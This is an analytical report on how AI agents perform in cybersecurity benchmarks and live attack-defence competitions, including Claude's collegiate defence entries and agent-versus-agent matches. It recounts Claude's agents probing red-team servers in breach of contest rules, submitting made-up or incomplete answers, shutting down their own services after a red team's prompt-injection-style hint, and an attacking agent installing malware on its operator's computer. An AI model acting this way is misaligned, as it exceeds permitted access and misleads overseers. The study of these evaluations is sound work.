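Detection is the hardest to score, because an attack can succeed without showing which flaw it used. The researchers run the attack on the current system and on copies with the known flaws repaired. An attack that works on the original but fails on a repaired copy must depend on the flaw repaired there. In one system, Lunary, a user could delete someone else's project. After the repair added an ownership check, the same attack deleted nothing.

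The researchers tested eight agents, with up to three attempts per task. Five of them show the pattern:

| Agent and model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, o3-high | 5 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| OpenAI Codex, o4-mini | 2 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
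| Custom agent, o3-high | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

With the same o3-high model, the coding tool Codex repaired 36 flaws and a simple custom agent repaired 14, so much of the skill at patching came from the tools. Hints also made a large difference to detection. When the researchers named the general type of flaw, the value of the bounties that the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. (Both sums add up all eight agents' results, so they count the same bounty again each time another agent finds it.)

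BountyBench's result of five out of 40 is compatible with XBOW's 433 accepted reports from the same year, because an agent that rarely finds a flaw in any given system can still find hundreds if it tries enough systems. XBOW could abandon an unpromising website, while the BountyBench agents had to work on the systems they were given and usually got no credit for an attack through a flaw missing from the researchers' list. However, the BountyBench agents could read the source code, which XBOW could not.

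BountyBench appears to have no scores for 2026 models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used the public results as of December 2025, which still covered agents such as Codex with o3-high.

Newer tests of patching suggest that BountyBench's 90% was too high. In *PatchBench* (2026), the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original attack in 97% of cases, but only 59% of its patches also passed further checks of security and correct program behavior. The figure for Atlantis, which won DARPA's contest, was 48%. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.7, whose patches stopped the known attack in 90% of 112 cases but passed the developers' own tests in 61%. BountyBench also checked that the patched system still worked, so its scores may be less inflated than those from testing the attack alone. However, Zhang, Ji and colleagues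 acknowledge that their checks could miss an incomplete repair.

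## Claude defending networks against human attackers in collegiate competitions

In collegiate network defense competitions, professional attackers spend a day or two breaking into each entrant's network, and they change their methods when something stops working. Anthropic has entered Claude as a defender in these events, competing against student teams. Its known placings are 10th of 28 and 6th of 9 in 2025, and 5th of 9 and 7th of 11 in 2026.

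### What the teams defend

A blue team acts as the new IT department of a company whose systems are already in poor shape. Every team starts with the same network, typically an even mix of Linux and Windows machines, according to Stanford Applied Cyber's *Cyber Defense*. The machines run websites, email and DNS, the service that turns domain names into network addresses.

At the 2026 Pacific Rim regional, eight students had to defend 13 machines that the organisers had deliberately misconfigured. Western Washington University's *WWU Cyber Defense Team claims third place at national cybersecurity competition* (2026) quotes the winning captain, Clay Molitor, on the difficulty of watching the attackers across so many different systems. The hardest technical job was securing Active Directory, the Microsoft software that controls who can log in to what, without breaking it.

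The injects at that event included drawing a network diagram, writing a password policy and writing a poem about good security practice. Volunteers playing customers interrupted with absurd requests, such as asking for help killing a spider or getting Russian hackers out of the walls.

Teams advance from qualifiers to regional finals and then to the nationals. Magill writes in *CCDC* that nine regions each send a team to the nationals and a wildcard contest fills the tenth place. Magill captained the University of Central Florida's team for most of the 2025–26 school year and competed in three nationals.

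### How the points add up

The north-eastern regional's even split between services and injects is close to the norm. At ALCCDC, another regional contest, each is worth "roughly half" of the possible points. Automatic checks test each service at fixed intervals. Failed checks and late injects earn no points.

Under the NCCDC rules, an incident report can win back points only if it describes what happened (including times and network addresses), what the attack affected, and how the team will repair the damage. NECCDL warns that a very poor report can increase the deduction.

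A made-up event offers 500 points for services and 25 points for each of 20 injects. A rejected answer scores zero. Fir and Oak are student teams, and Elm is a team of agents.

| | Fir | Elm | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service checks passed | 80% → 400 | 60% → 300 | 70% → 350 |
| Injects answered | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Injects accepted | 12 → 300 | 9 → 225 | 6 → 150 |
| Lost to attackers | −300 | −350 | −300 |
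| Won back by incident reports | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **500** | **275** | **200** |

Elm kept fewer services running than Oak and lost more to the attackers, and the judges rejected 11 of its 20 answers. It still finished ahead because it did more of the injects, the competition's written tasks. A team can therefore defend poorly and still finish in the middle, or defend well and finish low because it neglects its injects.

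### How the attackers adapt

According to MACCDC's *2025 Mid Atlantic Qualifier Team Packet*, the red team maps each team's network, tries to get in, and modifies whatever it gains control of. Attackers who get in usually leave themselves several hidden ways back, in case the defenders find one. They may also wait to use their access. Magill recalls that Central Florida did badly on the first day of the 2024 nationals and then won, partly because the red team began using its access to other teams' networks more aggressively.

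Central Florida's students had written a 30,000-line program called Red Baron to find intruders. According to Magill, attackers at both the 2026 regional and the nationals developed ways to break it and looked for it on the networks to work out which team was Central Florida. The program also seemed to do more to encourage attackers to disguise their malware than to help the students catch it. The team is now unsure whether to continue with it.

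Teams in the same event may face different attacks. At the 2026 Western regional, the red team's leader could raise or lower the pressure on particular teams, according to red team member qweary (2026) in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*. This matters for Claude because attackers may go easy on an experimental entrant or be especially tempted to target it.

### The two entries of 2025

Claude first competed in the Western region's eight-hour qualifier on 8 February 2025, where it placed 10th of 28. Anthropic calls this a preliminary experiment and says the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams, so the ranking probably overstates how well it defended. However, the researchers had also accidentally given Claude an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands, which hindered it.

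The regional final on 28 March was harder. It ran for 16 hours over two days, and the other eight teams had qualified. Claude had a better command-line tool this time, which presented the screen more as a person would see it. Anthropic also gave copies of Claude separate roles, such as hardening the network and responding to incidents. According to Anthropic, Claude kept its services running through attacks that did more damage to human teams' services. It still finished 6th of 9, presumably because it lost points on injects or in some other category, but Anthropic gives no breakdown.

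Claude did not have to defend physical equipment such as the vulnerable security cameras in the final, because reproducing the human teams' set-up was not feasible. Anthropic does not give the number of agents for either event. Axios reports that Anthropic's researchers provided only minimal help in the 2025 competitions, usually when Claude needed software installed.

### Fish and philosophy

As in the longer puzzle contests, Claude had to carry on from its own summaries whenever its context window was nearly full.

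One server in the regional final played an animation of an aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged in. The animation filled Claude's context, so the software summarised it and started a fresh copy of Claude from the summary, with no record that it had been trying to log in. Claude never got onto that server. The researcher who ran the entries told Axios that a person would have pressed Control-C to stop the animation.

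The software around the model contributed at least as much to the problem as the model did. A tool that discarded repetitive output, or a summary that always began with the current task, would probably have prevented it. Without such a fix, an attacker could deliberately cause the same memory loss by filling a screen with junk text.

The other memory failure occurred in the qualifier, when Claude eventually stopped working and produced what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination". Lucas says this happened when Claude was overwhelmed. Anthropic does not fully understand the behavior, but compares it to an "identity crisis" Claude had while running a small shop for about a month, and to the odd turns that long conversations between two copies of Claude can take.

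Repeated summarising may have contributed, since each summary builds on the last. If every summary kept 95% of the useful details, only about 36% would remain after twenty summaries. A defender can recover some of the lost details by inspecting the machines again, but the machines have no record of why it started an unfinished job. Losing track of its work also does more harm here than in a jeopardy contest, where the agent would fail to solve a puzzle. In network defense, the services it was looking after can keep failing checks until another agent or a person notices.

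### The Western regional of 2026

Anthropic returned the next year with many more agents. It ran two AI teams in the Western qualifier, but their placements are not known. It ran one AI team in the regional final on 27 and 28 March 2026, and that team finished 5th of 9.

The fullest account of that final is by qweary, a locksmith in their first year of red team work, who attacked Claude's network. qweary had also built Swarnam, an AI attack tool that part of the red team used, and so has an interest in making it look good, though the account is frank about the tool's faults. The account contains at least one error. It presents Claude's entry as probably the first by an all-AI blue team in a live sanctioned competition, but Claude had already competed a year earlier, in 2025.

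Two Anthropic research fellows fielded 30 to 40 agents, with no limit on model use. The agents had the same services and injects as the eight student teams, except for three pieces of equipment that had to be physically connected: a camera, a thermal printer and the control panel of a simulated hydroelectric plant. About 30 attackers took part over the two days, five of them from the national red team. Anthropic had also given each student team $100 worth of Claude use.

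Claude did worse than most of the student teams at keeping services running, and lost more points to the attackers. On injects, qweary believes Claude completed more responses than the other eight teams combined, but the officials judged more than half of its responses nonsensical, made up or incomplete.

That count probably includes several submissions for the same task. All nine teams received the same injects, so Claude could have answered more of them than the other eight teams combined only if the average student team answered fewer than one in eight. Even so, accepted answers probably explain how Claude came fifth with below-average defending, much as they put Elm ahead of Oak.

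An invented answer does little harm in a contest where it just earns no points. But a company manager who received hundreds of documents and knew that half were wrong would have to check them all, which could easily take up the time saved by having an agent write them.

### A letter to the red team

On the second day, each team received an inject to print a message on its thermal printer. Claude had no thermal printer, so it used an ordinary one to print a letter to the red team. In the letter, Claude boasted that it did not sleep, take breaks or forget. It also listed its achievements, including finding the attackers' control server, catching several back doors and filing seven incident reports.

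The red team replied that the address Claude had found was not that of the team's actual control server, and suggested that Claude look more closely at some of the services and files it assumed were its own. Just after that, another attacker took down Claude's router. When the router came back, the agents began restoring services but then started shutting them off, apparently to clear out intruders. They corrected themselves after losing significant time, and many services were slow to recover.

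qweary attributes the shutdown to the message. That is plausible, but the router outage came at almost the same moment and could also have made the agents suspect an intrusion. Nor was the suspicion baseless, because the attackers really had broken in. The agents' mistake was to respond so broadly that they did the attackers' work for them, like the bakery team that protected its order page by switching it off.

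Outsiders can influence a language model through any text it reads, a weakness known as prompt injection. The red team's message contained only a hint, not a command. People fall for similar tricks. At the 2026 nationals, attackers posing as competition volunteers in a chat persuaded a student team to hand over a username and password. The message to Claude is therefore weak evidence that agents are easier to fool than students, but it shows that an attacker could disrupt a whole network of agents with a few sentences.

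One of the back doors in Claude's letter was also a decoy. qweary had put an easily found account on all of the AI team's machines, hoping the defenders would remove it and feel falsely secure while better-hidden access survived, and this seemed to work.

### Probing the attackers

Claude then began scanning and probing the red team's servers. NCCDC rules punish this with immediate disqualification, although regions can vary the rules. The Western organisers talked to the AI team about the rules and did not disqualify Claude, so its fifth-place finish depended on some leniency.

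The published account does not mention whether the agents' instructions included the rule. The agents may never have received it, lost it in a summary or ignored it. Better instructions might be enough if they had forgotten or never seen the rule, but if they ignored it, blocking their network access to anything off-limits would be safer.

### The 2026 nationals

Only the top two student teams from the Western regional could go on to the nationals, so fifth place would not have been enough. Anthropic arranged for Claude to compete in the nationals anyway, on 24 and 25 April 2026, as an eleventh team alongside the ten student teams, and it finished seventh. Claude's team had up to 32 agents and little help from Anthropic employees, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

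Claude's place is unofficial because the NCCDC rules exclude exhibition teams from the rankings. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) counts ten teams and does not mention Claude. None of the accounts gives Claude's score, so it is unknown how many points separated it from the nearest teams.

The sixth-placed team offers some comparison. It was evidently the University of Texas at San Antonio, whose *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) reports a sixth-place finish. The students had to rebuild their main identity systems from scratch while business requests kept coming in.

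In *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals*, qweary (2026), one of the people who attacked the sixth-placed team, calls it the best blue team they had ever faced. It was the first team to find malware that the red team had deployed against everyone, and the only one that stayed up when the attackers activated it. Claude finished one place behind this team, which is respectable, but by this account its services must have gone down with the others.

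Each blue team at the nationals faced two to four dedicated attackers. Claude faced two, the security veterans David Cowen and Evan Anderson. The number of people is a poor guide to the strength of the attack, because the pair relied heavily on Claude Code to organise and carry it out, sometimes leaving it running while they went to get food. Much of the match was therefore Claude against Claude, with experienced people directing only the attacking side.

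The Star reported that during one lunch, an attacking agent noticed that a blue team had installed new software, found the default password, broke in and shared the password with the other agents. Cowen and Anderson were attacking the AI team, so the software was presumably Claude's. If so, the defending agents made a basic mistake by not changing the default password.

### What AI changed for the attackers

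At the Western regional, qweary submitted more than 30 findings on the first day, compared with 5 to 10 per event before building Swarnam. The organisers eventually asked the red team to submit only findings that were new, creative or particularly damaging.

Swarnam's main benefit was organisation. At an earlier event, 8 to 12 attackers had faced 45 blue teams, and a newcomer could not remember the state of every machine. Swarnam logged each way in, so its operator could pass access to teammates or quickly change the pressure on a blue team. It also put attack ideas into practice before the defenders could close the gap.

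The increase in findings overstates Swarnam's effect. The organisers had nearly doubled the number of scored services since earlier events, so there was more to break into, and a first-year attacker would have improved during the season anyway. Four of the eight student attackers used Swarnam and four did not, which allows a rough comparison. qweary calls the difference in output immense but gives no numbers for either group. The four who worked by hand may have learned more than those who used the tool.

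Other attackers described similar strengths and some serious errors. Dan Borges, who ran agents at the nationals, told The Star that they let him "go fast" and "go wide". But one agent installed malware on Borges's own computer to study it. Cowen thought the agents were only as good as the people using them, and he and Anderson limited theirs to narrow tasks.

Attacking agents also had trouble with long jobs. Halfway through the first day of the nationals, one copy of Swarnam could not handle all the work, and qweary had to start a second. The tool also failed to cover its tracks despite repeated instructions, which its operator noticed only by watching the screen. Such lapses usually do less harm to an attacker, who may have several other ways into the network, than to a defender, who can lose points for hours because of one unguarded service.

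The change looked less impressive from the students' side. Magill says that the blue teams at the nationals had only a chat assistant, while the red team had no restrictions and swamped them with automated tests of all their web applications at once. Magill thinks the attackers became noisier and less methodical, and that students learned little from facing them. Kalen McNab, on the winning team, instead told Dakota State University that the attackers tried to avoid detection. Both accounts could be right, because different people attacked each team.

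The defenders also had to protect their AI accounts. At the Western regional, an attacker broke into the student teams' networks, stole the credentials for their Claude accounts and read every conversation in them, including questions about billing.

### What four mid-table places can support

Converting the places into the share of rivals that Claude beat makes the four events easier to compare:

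| Event | Rivals behind Claude | Claude's agents | Attack on Claude | Students' AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 18 of 27 (67%) | Not published | Lighter than on the human teams | Not reported |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 3 of 8 (38%) | Not published | Human red team, strength not described | Not reported |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 30–40 | About 30 attackers shared by nine teams, some using AI | $100 of Claude use per team |
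| Nationals, April 2026 | 4 of 10 (40%) | Up to 32 | Two attackers, using AI | Chat only |

The results are good evidence that agents with little human help can run a network under live attack for 16 hours and still beat some capable student teams. The four teams that finished behind Claude at the nationals had all qualified through regional competitions. Claude's puzzle results could not have provided this evidence, because Claude did not face live attackers in the puzzles.

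These results are poor evidence of progress. Claude rose by one place in the Western regional between 2025 and 2026, which could be luck. Conditions had also changed. The attackers and rival student teams now had AI, and the network was larger, but Claude had a newer model and dozens of agents. The exact model is uncertain. The letter in March was signed as Claude Opus, without a version number, and no account names the model used at the nationals. That same month, Anthropic limited its latest model, Claude Mythos, to a small number of organisations, so the entry may not have used Anthropic's best model.

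It is also hard to say how fair the contests were to the students. Eight people faced 30 or more agents with unlimited use of the model, and nobody has published the cost of that use. At the Western regional, attackers repeatedly set off the lights and sirens on the students' control panels, and teams that unplugged their panels lost points. Claude had no panel, and the accounts do not explain how the organisers scored its missing equipment. Claude also had disadvantages, such as being unable to operate anything by hand.

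A better measure would report each part of the score separately. Claude's services reportedly held up better than some human teams' in March 2025 and worse than most in March 2026, yet its overall place hardly changed. Anthropic probably has much of the information needed to explain this, because its own logging system handled the traffic from the Claude accounts it sponsored on both sides in 2026. Its list of articles from the research team behind the 2025 write-up runs to June 2026 and includes no report on either event.

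## Controlled contests between AI agents

At the 2026 collegiate nationals, Claude agents worked on both sides, but people directed the attackers and the two sides had different jobs. Alias Robotics, which develops the agent CAI, has run smaller contests in which both teams consist of agents and start with identical machines. The all-machine final of 2016 was also symmetrical, but its systems mostly followed fixed policies, whereas a language model could in principle detect what its opponent is doing and change its plan.

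The company's researchers wanted to test the common prediction that AI agents will help attackers more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same prediction. An attacker can fail many times and needs only one way in, while a defender has to stop every attack without breaking anything.

### Twenty-three matches with Claude on both sides

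For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box's Battlegrounds platform. Each team received a copy of the same vulnerable Linux machine and ran two agents at once for 15 minutes, one attacking and one defending. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4 inside the CAI framework. The attacker knew only the address of the rival machine, while the defender had the administrator password for its own. Model fees totaled $194, or about $4 per team per match.

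The researchers used the logs to count how often attackers achieved "initial access", meaning they logged in to the rival machine or ran commands on it, and how often defenders "patched", meaning they repaired at least one flaw. With two teams in each match, attackers and defenders each had 46 chances. Attackers got in 13 times (28.3%) and defenders patched 25 times (54.3%). According to Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal.

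They then made the definition of a successful defense stricter:

| What counts as success | Teams | Rate | Chance of such a gap from the attackers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 13 of 46 | 28.3% | |
| Defender patches at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% | 2% |
| Defender patches and keeps full availability | 11 of 46 | 23.9% | 81% |
| Defender patches, keeps full availability and no attacker gets in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% | 21% |

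The defenders' lead disappears once availability is counted, because 14 of the 25 teams that patched a flaw also lost availability points. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Attackers still got into the systems of four of the other 11 teams, either before the patch or through a different flaw.

The data are too imprecise to support Balassone and colleagues' description of the result as near parity. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval for the attackers' lead runs from about −4 to +30 percentage points, so the matches are consistent with either a large advantage for attackers or none.

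### Whether the two rates can be compared

Patching was easier than gaining initial access in this set-up. The defender could log in as administrator and read every file, and it had to fix only one flaw to succeed. The attacker had to find a flaw from outside and exploit it.

Both sides competed over one outcome, whether the attacker got in. Attackers failed 33 times out of 46, so by that measure defense succeeded 72% of the time. But this measure credits defenders for attacks that would have failed anyway. The strictest definition can undercount successes, because a team that keeps intruders out gets no credit if its defender found nothing to patch. Defenders' success rate in the same matches therefore ranges from 15% to 72%, depending on the definition. The researchers' best-supported conclusion is that the answer depends on what people expect a defender to do.

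A similar problem affects evidence from fixed targets. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) cites BountyBench as showing that leading agents are better at patching than at exploiting. That was true of the coding agents BountyBench tested, but not of every custom agent.

The effective sample is also smaller than 46. The results list only 19 different machines, four of which were used twice. On three of those four, every defender produced a patch, and those three machines account for 12 of the 25 patches. If each machine counts once, the rates become 47% for patching and 32% for initial access, a gap that chance could easily produce. The two teams in a match also tended to succeed or fail together because they had the same machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched or neither did.

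### How far the agents responded to each other

Every agent faced a live opponent, but there is little sign that the opponent's moves mattered much. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 patched machines (32%) and 5 of the 21 unpatched ones (24%). Patching presumably did not invite attacks. Obvious flaws are easy for both sides to find, so the same machines would tend to be both patched and broken into. Still, if defenders had regularly shut attackers out, the break-in rate would probably have been lower on patched machines. The published results do not give the time of each patch and break-in, and Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes could not tell whether an attack failed because of the defense or because the attacker made a mistake or did nothing.

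The scores suggest that the two agents in each match had little effect on each other. Twelve matches ended in draws. In ten of the other 11, the winner captured no more flags than the loser but kept more availability points. The researchers credit three wins to flags, but in two of those matches both teams captured one flag. A team that neither attacked nor changed its own machine would have scored 200, provided its services stayed up. Only five of the 46 teams scored more than that, and 17 scored less.

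Captured flags decided only one match. The attacker logged in to a file server that allowed anonymous access and downloaded a command history containing a database password. The same password worked for remote login, which gave it the first flag. It then found that the machine ran an old version of Python with administrator rights, and used it to read the second flag. Its team won by 350 points to 100 despite losing 150 availability points. The mistakes it exploited were ordinary and had been there from the start, and the rival defender had noticed a flaw but patched nothing.

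The agents were not fully autonomous. People sometimes had to redirect them, for example by suggesting another way to open a remote connection, and the agents did not always follow the advice. The fifteen-minute matches also left little time to respond to an intrusion. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches there with a newer model.

### CAIBench: many ties

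In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) replaced the closed platform with ten machines of their own. Matches lasted 20 minutes, and each team again had one attacker and one defender. The rules barred defenders from changing passwords or blocking all incoming connections.

The organisers' system checked each service once a minute. A working service earned 13 points and a failing one lost 5, so a service that passed all 20 checks earned 260 points. An attacker could earn 100 points for an ordinary user's flag and 200 for the administrator's. A defender that broke its own service for six minutes would therefore be 108 points worse off, slightly more than a rival would gain from the ordinary user's flag.

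Alias Robotics entered its own model, alias1, against two others, with one result for each machine:

| Opponent | alias1 won | Tied | alias1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The researchers interpret the ties as a sign that the models were similarly capable, but two teams that achieve nothing also tie, and the researchers note how few attacks succeeded. The results also varied by machine. On the easy machine Cowsay, alias1 beat GPT-5 and lost to Claude, while on Fortress, rated the hardest, it lost to GPT-5 and beat Claude. With so few matches, the ranking of the three models could easily change in a rerun.

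Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also conclude that models know far more than they can do, from models' scores of 70–89% on knowledge quizzes and "20–40% success" in attack-defense matches. But the second figure is a win rate. Two equally good players can't both win more than half their matches, and every tie lowers their win rates further, however skilled they are, but both could score 100% on a quiz. The observation that few attacks succeeded is better evidence for the conclusion.

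The team then compared whole agents, running CAI with alias1 against Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two others, on only the two easiest machines. It reports that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent, but that figure compares CAI's best scores from four matchups with each rival's scores from a single matchup. CAI still had a clear lead on average, taking about 70% of the available points against 43% for Claude Code and Codex. The researchers had built CAI, alias1 and the machines, so matches run by an outside group would be more convincing.

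### Guidance from game theory

Three months later, in January 2026, *Cybersecurity AI: A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, tried to make agents take their opponent into account. As the agents work, a language model reads their logs and draws an attack graph, a map of the steps that could lead to a flag. A program then calculates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The model then turns the result into advice, which is added to the agents' instructions.

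Suppose an attacker can get in through a website or with a stolen password, and a defender can watch only one route at a time. When it watches the right one, the defender catches 90% of website attacks but only 45% of stolen-password attacks. If it always watches the website, the attacker will use the password. The defender's best policy is to watch the website a third of the time and passwords two-thirds of the time. The chance of catching the attacker is then 30% on either route (1/3 × 90% = 2/3 × 45% = 30%), so the attacker gains nothing by switching. The real calculation also allows for an attacker that moves along the graph between inspections.

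The study used alias1 for every team and gave the advice to the attacker, the defender or both. It reports 25 matches per pairing and gives the results as percentages. With 25 matches, every percentage would be a multiple of 4, but most are not. The table therefore shows the most likely counts, based on 17 to 22 matches per pairing, as wins–ties–losses for the guided team.

| Who received advice | Opponent | Cowsay | Pingpong |
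|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | No advice | 7–5–9 | 4–12–5 |
| Defender only | No advice | 12–3–6 | 5–12–3 |
| Both, from separate graphs | No advice | 9–4–4 | 3–12–7 |
| Both, from one shared graph | No advice | 8–6–7 | 11–4–6 |
| Both, from one shared graph | Both, from separate graphs | 11–6–3 | 9–9–3 |

Advising only the attacker did not help. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that guided attackers kept trying one route after it had stopped working. If so, the advice made them respond less to their opponent. Advising only the defender looks better, with 17 wins and 9 losses over the two machines, but a gap of that size would not be unusual by chance.

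On Pingpong, the shared version beat unguided teams by the "roughly 2:1" ratio that the study promotes. On Cowsay, it won eight and lost seven, and its combined record of 19 wins and 13 losses could well be luck. Its 20 wins and 6 losses against the separately guided pair are much harder to attribute to luck, but those two teams differed in more than their graphs. In the shared version, the attacker and defender could also see each other's work, so when the attacker found a flaw in the rival machine, the defender could see what to patch. Separating this benefit from that of game theory would require a team that shared its work but received no advice.

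### RAND's case for active defenders

RAND, a policy research institute, took up the question of opponents because its puzzles had become too easy. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported an earlier experiment on whether AI help made people better at hacking, in which the improvement was not statistically significant. RAND then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code with two 2026 models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. People intervened only when a process hung.

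RAND concludes that tests of offensive ability should include defenders who can detect an attack and counter it. One reason is that a test every model passes can't distinguish between models or show how much more dangerous the next one is. The other is that AI may also strengthen defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure. RAND's results support the first reason well but provide little evidence for the second, since no defender took part. RAND also warns that tests with defenders cost more and that their results depend on the defender's skill.

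Britain's AI Security Institute says its simulated networks, too, still lack active defenders. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, a newer version of Mythos has now completed all the simulations, and the institute is building harder tests with active defenses.

### What happened when defenders were added

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, comes closest to the test RAND wants. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in every run and also defended in the main runs. Defending agents cut the number of flags the attacker captured to zero on two networks, but the details make that result less impressive than it sounds.

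With no defenders on the larger network, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, although the study's summary implies it captured all of them. When defenders were added, they stopped the attacker by blocking incoming traffic to every machine, which made all the servers unreachable. The study did not score availability, but CAIBench's rules would have forbidden this defense, and in most attack-defense contests it would have ruined the team's score. Placing a single defender on one machine kept the network more usable, but the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags.

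The clearest case of one agent exploiting another's response occurred on the enterprise network. The defender changed all the users' passwords but left the factory login on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new passwords. The attacker logged in to the monitoring system, read the commands and used an administrator's new password to take over the network. It gained control of 6 machines in just over 12 hours. Without a defender, it had gained control of 11 machines in about four hours in one run but only 6 in another, partly because some workstations crashed. One defended run is not enough to show that the defender reduced the damage.

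On a military-style network, the defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get around the block, using false addresses and a tunnel through another service, but took over nothing. With no defender, the attacker had taken over 16 machines, but only after about 48 hours over five sessions. The attacker also took over nothing when the researchers replaced the defender with a weaker model that put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Strong passwords and limits on login attempts, already in place, were the main reason the attack failed in that run, and they probably helped in the first one too.

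In both networks, the defender had a 30-minute head start, a full map and every administrator password. A company's security team might have the map and passwords, but it would rarely know an attack was about to begin.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, ran 18 trials of an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group against a small company network. The defending agents could only request actions from a fixed list, and a separate program rejected anything in the wrong format. The agents contained the attack in 13 trials. In four of the five failures, the program rejected their reports, and in the other, the agent decided to do nothing. These restrictions prevent an agent from improvising a blanket shutdown like the one that emptied the larger network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, but a formatting mistake can leave the attack running.

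*ZERO-APT* (2026) makes the agents take turns. The attacker acts, the defender inspects the system's logs, and a third agent judges the round and updates the situation before the next one. A match lasts at most 8 to 12 rounds, depending on the scenario. Each side always gets a chance to respond to the other, which the 15-minute matches could not guarantee. But the attacker has to wait while the defender reads the logs, so the format can't show whether a defender would have noticed the attack in time.
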